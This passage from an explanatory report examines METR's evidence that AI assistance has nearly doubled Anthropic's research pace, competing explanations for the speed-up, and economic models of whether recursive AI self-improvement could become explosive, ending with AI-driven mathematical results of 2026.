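That interval covers random error but not the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimates ranged from 1.1, almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them distorts the comparison and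 1.9 is the better estimate.

The newest scores are also the hardest to measure, because Anthropic's strongest models now get most of the questions right on many of its tests.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could instead show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Anthropic had recently published an estimate of about 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. But these models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. dprkay (2026), a forum writer who redrew METR's chart, noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of theirs. These two may be other versions of those public models.

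In one of the redrawn charts, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start using the new model, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay accepts that the pace may now be about double but thinks it was nearer 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

| Way of estimating the change in AECI growth | New pace divided by old pace |
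|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Almost all these estimates point to a speed-up, but several are well short of a doubling. They also cover only tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how these scores relate to broader real-world ability.

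### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace is really only 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

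The guess applies to the acceleration in the autumn of 2026, and METR thinks that other factors probably influenced its beginnings in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Mythos Preview could still have had an unusually large training run, because one large run can raise scores without making them climb faster afterwards.

METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it has done so mainly by making people faster.

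Not all of Anthropic's staff gave AI the main credit. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. METR lists non-AI causes and an unusually slow period before October 2025 as reasons its estimate could be too high. The estimate could also be too low, for example if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than METR believes.

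### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public statements have moved towards METR's conclusion during 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other criticisms, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

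Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than twofold.

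METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

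Anthropic uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for concluding that AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic must see or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research caused the increase, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

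In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then.

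The difference between "has crossed" and "may imminently cross" is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. The answer also depends on the baseline. By late 2025, Anthropic's staff were already using Claude for much of their work, so METR's comparison period may include some help from AI. The speed-up would be larger if measured against a period before that help. But the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* earlier rate, so the speed-up would be smaller if progress was unusually slow between March 2024 and October 2025. The condition about causes is easier to meet, since it requires only that AI's role be plausible.

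### Why doubling progress could take ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Part of the reason is that effective compute depends on both training compute and methods, and researchers improve only the methods. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better methods must account for all of it.

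Suppose that training compute and better methods each used to multiply effective compute by 4 every year, for a total of 16. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 16 × 16, or 256-fold. Training compute still supplies a factor of 4, so better methods have to supply the remaining 64. That is 4 × 4 × 4, or three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. In general:

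a = 1 + (m − 1) / s

Here m is the overall speed-up, s is the share of earlier growth (measured in logarithms) that came from better methods, and a is the speed-up in algorithmic progress. If m is 2, then a is 3 when s is one-half and 2.5 when s is two-thirds. These values match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

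Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, the same type of formula that Kwa used for code and other work:

rate of algorithmic progress = A × L^α × C^(1 − α)

L is research labour, including the help people get from AI; C is experiment compute; and A is a constant. The exponent α sets how much labour matters. If labour and compute matter equally, α is one half, and the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it without extra experiment compute therefore takes nine times the labour.

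Even that would start the faster pace but not sustain it, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose an extra year of progress makes the next ideas 30 percent harder to find. Research input then has to be 1.3 times as large to keep up the pace. If labour alone provides the increase, it has to be multiplied by 1.3 squared, or about 1.7, so an uplift of 6 would have to rise to about 10.

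Cotra's own estimate is also about 10, though she thinks the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything from reading to meetings going ten times as fast. That would usually be a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models.

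This is much higher than the uplift of 1.5 to 3 that trials, surveys and counts of code suggest. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt earlier in the year considered even an uplift of 4 very unlikely, using a similar definition.

The calculation also works in reverse. Kwa (2026) put the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, so algorithmic progress would be 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times. That matches both METR's estimate with all developers' models and the low end of its plausible range. It is also close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

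AI help alone can explain a doubling of the pace only if uplift rose very quickly after the spring. That is possible, because Anthropic's researchers have since had stronger models, including some that outsiders can't use. If uplift didn't rise that quickly, either something else also contributed or the speed-up is smaller than AECI indicates.

### Did Anthropic repeat OpenAI's speed-up a year late?

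The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning (RL) explains what METR attributes to AI assistance. Anthropic's break in late 2025 resembles OpenAI's in 2024, which nobody attributed to coding agents, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may have started using RL at scale later than OpenAI.

The history of the whole industry supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the 2024 break to reasoning models and the growing use of RL. If AI assistance had since doubled every company's pace again, the industry's pace would have doubled a second time, but it has not. The explanation also fits the smaller speed-up that METR found when it included other developers.

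METR's point about non-AI factors in late 2025 partly answers the objection. An expansion of RL could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could then have become its main cause during 2026. Cotra reads the assessment this way, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI.

Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but OpenAI's lasted longer without much help from coding agents, so the duration doesn't settle whether AI is the cause. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle it either, because RL started as a small part of total training compute. METR saw data on RL and on training compute in each area, so it could have checked how quickly Anthropic expanded RL, but readers can't.

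The timing poses a difficulty for this objection, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's break. The objection holds only if Anthropic used RL on a modest scale at first and expanded it greatly later in the year. That is plausible, since OpenAI also increased its RL spending in steps. The public evidence isn't enough to decide between this account and METR's.

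### Does experiment compute deserve nearly half the credit?

Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers, but argues that METR gives it too much credit. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the formula is again Cobb-Douglas, with exponents that come from a model by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

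If AI triples what researchers can do and experiment compute does not change, progress becomes 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast. But Anthropic would then have good reason to buy more compute, because each extra computer is more useful when there are three times as many ideas ready to test. If the price of computers stays the same, the best response in this model is to triple compute too. That speeds up progress by a further factor of 3^0.45, or 1.64, making it three times as fast overall.

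Because the factors multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to their exponents, with 55 percent for AI's labour and 45 percent for compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI's labour and 36 percent to experiment compute. The other 20 percent remains unexplained.

The extra compute would also make METR's estimate easier to reconcile with the measured uplift. The table applies Tadepalli's exponents to several possible speed-ups, on the assumption that better methods previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

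| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed without extra experiment compute | Labour uplift needed if experiment compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 19 | 5 |

An uplift of about 3, the top of the range that other evidence supports, would double overall progress only with matching compute. Otherwise, the uplift would have to be more than 7.

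Some of the interviews fit Tadepalli's account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, includes a researcher's remark that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said that code no longer held them back, but ideas and compute did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but did not say the same about experiment compute.

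Tadepalli concedes that the argument has a weak point. Extra computers probably get more expensive as a company needs more of them, because it has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. Anthropic would then add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But according to Barlark, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling in its use. Slow planning could have a similar effect, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because dividing up compute is a constant concern at the company.

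A larger exponent for labour would also raise the estimate of AI's contribution. Tadepalli replies that, by Epoch AI's estimates, AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If their spending reflects what each input contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do. No public figures show how much its experiment compute grew, and figures from OpenAI raise some doubt about whether companies respond in this way. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI coding tools about tenfold after July, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If each experiment used as much compute as before, compute per researcher did not rise with AI labour. But experiments may have become larger or better chosen, which a count would not show.

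Grendel1209 uses the same data to argue against METR. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should also see a large effect. The challenge is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. A researcher who uses AI to discard nine bad ideas before testing them will run fewer experiments and may learn more.

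The dispute is partly about what it means for AI to cause an acceleration. If Anthropic bought more computers only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, the extra progress would not have happened without AI, and METR could fairly credit AI with all of it. Tadepalli allows that METR may have counted this way. The role of computers still matters for the future, because a speed-up that needs ever more of them can stall when a company can't get them. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months.

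### Can readers trust evidence they cannot see?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose when a conclusion depended on withheld evidence.

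A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe. This material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to check the 80 percent estimate or choose between nostalgebraist's and Tadepalli's explanations. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic cancelled that part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

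It is hard to guess which way secrecy might bias the result. A company about to sell shares could benefit from appearing to progress quickly. But Anthropic also had reasons to appear slower, since a doubling would bring it to its own warning threshold and its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Nobody could have known from the public version of the August risk report alone that Anthropic considered a doubling plausible. This difference between the report's two versions is a reason to value outside access, even with redactions.

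Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published figures, and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. But publishing the full report might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to read it.

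Outsiders will be able to check the pace more easily than its cause. As Anthropic releases its internal models, other groups can test them and see whether the scores keep rising at the new rate. To work out how much of the rise came from AI, they would also need to know how quickly Anthropic's experiment compute, RL training and research staff had grown.

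## Could faster AI research feed on itself until it reaches superintelligence?

It could, but nobody knows whether it would. AI progress would keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Estimates differ on whether this would happen. Research also needs computers for experiments, and if better thinking can't make up for a shortage of them, progress can't go faster than companies can build data centres.

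### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the imagined machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes this passage but argues that an explosion doesn't have to follow. Each machine might be better than the last at finding improvements, but the difficulty of finding them might grow faster than the machines' ability. Many technologies have feedback loops that don't lead to explosive growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Even so, the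 compute that a dollar buys has grown at a fairly steady rate of 1.5 times a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues.

The modern version of Good's argument usually concerns software alone, because new chips and data centres take years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the moment AI can do every part of AI research. The computers that train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so research labour would suddenly become plentiful. But the first such AI might be slow. If it needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

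### The feedback loop as an equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of computers, and let R be the total research done so far. Then:

S = R^r

The exponent r, the return to research, is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Once AI does all the research, the amount it does each month is proportional to S.

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of:

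2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last but takes 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, each needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, so software grows exponentially. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
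| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Third doubling | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fourth doubling | 73 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Total time for ten doublings | 4.4 years | 300 days | 131 days |

Even in the slowing case, with r at 0.7, the first 32-fold improvement in software takes just under ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this with the yearly improvement in frontier AI today from all sources, including new hardware. This improvement would also start from AI that could already do a researcher's whole job.

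With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 145 days, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good on day 145. That can't happen, because a fixed set of chips can do only so many operations a second and any useful task requires some of them. Near that limit, more research achieves nothing and r falls to zero. Progress would start to slow once r dropped below 1, probably long before software reached the limit.

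How far software could improve before then is mostly guesswork. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to be just above human ability. The first AI that can automate research will probably need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that methods could improve a lot. Tom Davidson estimated the limit for Forethought's later simulations by interviewing people about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed.

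Training time could slow the loop much sooner. In the table, the tenth doubling at r = 1.5 takes less than four days, while training a frontier model takes months. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time, cutting a two-month run to about three weeks. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it.

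### Estimates of the return to research

Economists were estimating r for other fields long before AI could do any research. Their usual starting point is an equation by Charles Jones from 1995:

growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

E is research effort and θ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The return r is λ/β, and the simpler equation above is the case where λ is 1. When both effort and technology grow steadily, r is also technology's growth rate divided by effort's growth rate.

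In their 2020 study *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used this ratio and found that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors takes ever more research. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they put r at about 0.32 for productivity in the whole American economy, and Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last.

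The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion, which depends on how quickly they get harder. Ideas get harder to find even when r is well above 1. Chip researchers, for example, have needed more and more effort to keep up their pace, yet Forethought cites estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both may be too high.

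The most detailed evidence on software comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value slightly above 1 is quite possible.

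The estimates for four other fields rely only on an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing relevant papers. The table gives the central estimates and what each would imply if AI did all the research.

| Field | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
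| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but none is reliably above 1. For computer vision, the 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The vision estimate measures how efficiently models train, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how little data they need, but the feedback equation needs a measure of how much research AI can do with a given amount of hardware.

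A bigger problem is deciding whose research to count. Suppose that software efficiency grows by 60 percent a year and the number of people in the field by 40 percent. Then r is about 1.4, because software efficiency doubles about 1.4 times for each doubling of the field. But if most of the progress comes from a smaller group growing by 80 percent a year, r is only about 0.8. Erdil and colleagues warn that the data often can't show which group to count. In many cases, no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

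Forethought first raises the estimates to between about 1 and 4, because they leave out improvements made after training and new abilities that can't be expressed as efficiency. It then lowers them to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from a period when researchers had more hardware every year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 0.7 times as long at the top. Both adjustments are judgements, so the range mainly shows that the threshold could be met. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree chiefly because the existing work relies on flawed data and models.

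The equation also treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead separates two effects of better software: AI gets more research done per unit of compute, and it can do tasks that only people could do before. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do a tenth of the work, even unlimited AI labour could speed up research no more than tenfold. Any further speedup would require AI to learn more of the tasks.

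The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to overcome this limit. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI companies mostly want to know what works, not why. A persistent search through combinations of known ideas, which AI already does well in mathematics, could therefore advance AI research considerably.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

People still do much of the research, so today's loop is weaker than the one in the equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates its strength by multiplying r by two other factors:

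strength = r × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress

If the feedback loop's strength is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or computers. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so r, the ratio of their growth rates, is about 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, models gain about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The loop would therefore reach a strength of 1 if each extra point raised research effort by about 15 percent.

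Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff reported a fourfold uplift this spring, which is probably too high. Even if that figure is right and they started from no uplift, research effort rose by only about 9 percent per point, which gives a strength of 0.56. This is an average over the whole period, and the strength may have increased recently, since the newest models help researchers far more than early ones did.

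With a loop of that strength, an extra unit of progress leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. AI could therefore double a company's pace, as METR thinks it has nearly done at Anthropic, while the loop is still well below the threshold for self-sustaining progress.

The loop might also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. AI tends to help most where it can test an improvement quickly, such as making existing code run faster. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI can improve only one. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 100 to 55, but making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total only to 50.5. Progress would look explosive until the process AI can't improve made up most of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such an episode a "growth spurt".

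### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Most of these estimates treat research as a single quantity, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If AI does a thousand times as much thinking and the number of computers stays the same, the ideas may have to wait to be tested.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When the two start out equally important, research effort is:

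effort = (½ × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

C is experiment compute and L is labour, each relative to its starting level. When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used for Anthropic. The table shows how much effort rises when labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
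| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |

If σ is below 1, compute limits the pace of research no matter how much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that software alone could then cause an explosion only if each advance made the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1 and labour and compute matter equally, an explosion needs an r above 2. If σ is above 1, the original threshold of r = 1 applies.

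Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per researcher between 2014 and 2024. As compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used far more of it per researcher, as expected if compute can easily replace labour. The estimate was 2.58, which means that the two are easy to substitute for each other.

Frontier models also got much larger over the same period, so experiments near their size needed more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of their model, in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than pay, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra thinking would not help without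 extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and staff counts that include people outside research. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect their results, but any change in it over time would. The assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which that version is supposed to measure.

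Forethought lists several ways AI researchers could get more out of a fixed number of computers. They could catch mistakes before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and think harder about which experiment to do next. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And they could concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models.

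Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If someone found a way to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But this wouldn't help if the useful experiments were those close to the frontier, because companies would use the same software to build larger frontier models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the limit remains even if researchers can learn from models a thousandth of the size. They would get a one-time, thousandfold increase in the number of experiments they could run, but the number would then stay fixed unless AI kept getting better at using small models to predict large ones.

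The main question is therefore whether discoveries made at small scale still work at large scale. The history of the transformer gives some support to both sides. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, which suggests that progress was limited by a shortage of thought. But Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the transformer's advantage appeared only as training runs grew, so inventing it sooner would have helped less at first.

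History may also be a poor guide to research on fixed hardware. Forethought accepts that researchers may have made easy discoveries each time a new scale of computing became available. Without new hardware, ideas could run out faster than past estimates of r imply. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that need large computers because they expected to have them. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't.

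A shortage of reliable feedback could stall the loop even if computers were plentiful. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no change to its basic design, because the rules of those games determine who won. AI research has similarly clear feedback when the goal is faster code, but not when it is a more sensible or more inventive model. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers, because an AI that can't tell whether its successor is better may make it worse.

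### How fast can the supply of compute grow?

In practice, the amount of hardware will also grow while software improves, which makes an explosion more likely. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total capacity of the world's AI chips grows more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued, with the largest runs growing fourfold a year, their share of the world's capacity would be 2.6 times as large after five years, a trend that can't continue indefinitely.

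Growth in spending has contributed more to the supply of new compute than better chips have. Genewein and colleagues estimate that annual spending on AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise almost 100-fold in five years. If spending stopped growing, better chips would expand the supply of new compute only 1.5-fold a year.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a November securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that level, it would take 13 years to bring in $895 billion, but it would take less than two if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third. Anthropic is therefore betting that very fast growth will continue. It also made an operating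 loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

Such spending could also form a feedback loop, since better models bring in money for more computers, which help to produce better models. This loop and the software loop could together keep progress accelerating even if neither was strong enough alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the conditions for this but leaves measuring their combined strength to later work. The spending loop is slower than the software loop because even if an AI could design chips in a day, factories would still need time to make them.

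Data centres need electricity and land as well as money, and nearby residents can object. At least 20 American projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The projects abandoned over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments alone. Opposition on that scale can delay particular sites but hasn't stopped the overall expansion.

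Compute growth could slow even if nothing goes wrong. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied the effects in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), using OpenAI's own forecasts of its computing budget up to 2030. Their model assumes that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future compute growth / past compute growth

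These growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose compute has been growing 3.75-fold a year, the product of Genewein and colleagues' two figures, and its growth slows to 1.5-fold a year because spending levels off. Horizons would then grow only 31 percent as fast, so a doubling time of 110 days would lengthen to almost a year. Progress from tasks that take people a week to tasks that take them a year would require about 5.5 years instead of 1.7.

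If algorithms kept improving at their old pace of threefold a year, the slowdown would be much milder, with effective compute growing at 62 percent of its former logarithmic rate. The forecast instead assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

The relationship is looser than the formula implies, since METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. The formula is also based on years when people did nearly all the research. Algorithmic progress could continue through a compute slowdown if AI labour can replace experiments. Otherwise, a levelling-off in spending would slow both hardware growth and the algorithmic research meant to compensate for it.

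## Do the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 carry over to other work?

The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 probably carry over to the parts of AI research where a computer can check the result. There is much less evidence that they carry over to open-ended work, in which someone has to decide what is worth doing or judge how well it was done. The best models still fall short of professionals at open-ended work. They are improving, but there are too few tests to show how fast.

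AI has advanced further in mathematics than in any other field of research. If AI research is similar enough to mathematics, the software feedback loop could soon run with little human labour.

### The results of autumn 2026

Five famous questions received answers within about two months.

| Question | Date in 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | True. For many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P equals NP |
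| L = BPL | Reported in October | True. When memory is very scarce, programs that make random choices can solve no more problems than programs that don't |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | True. The non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on one line |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 24 November | 9/4. Multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method needs fewer |
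| VP versus VNP | Reported in December | They differ. Some polynomials that are easy to define would take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute |

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the first two. The models also found the matrix exponent. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Quanta Magazine reported two proofs for VP versus VNP. The better-known P versus NP question, whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, was still open on 3 December.

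The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The matrix result concerns a more practical subject, since computers multiply matrices constantly. It contradicted many researchers' expectation that the exponent would be 2. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method that students learn.

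Benchmark scores in mathematics rose just as quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98) and solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can't measure further progress.

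### Who did the work, and who checked it

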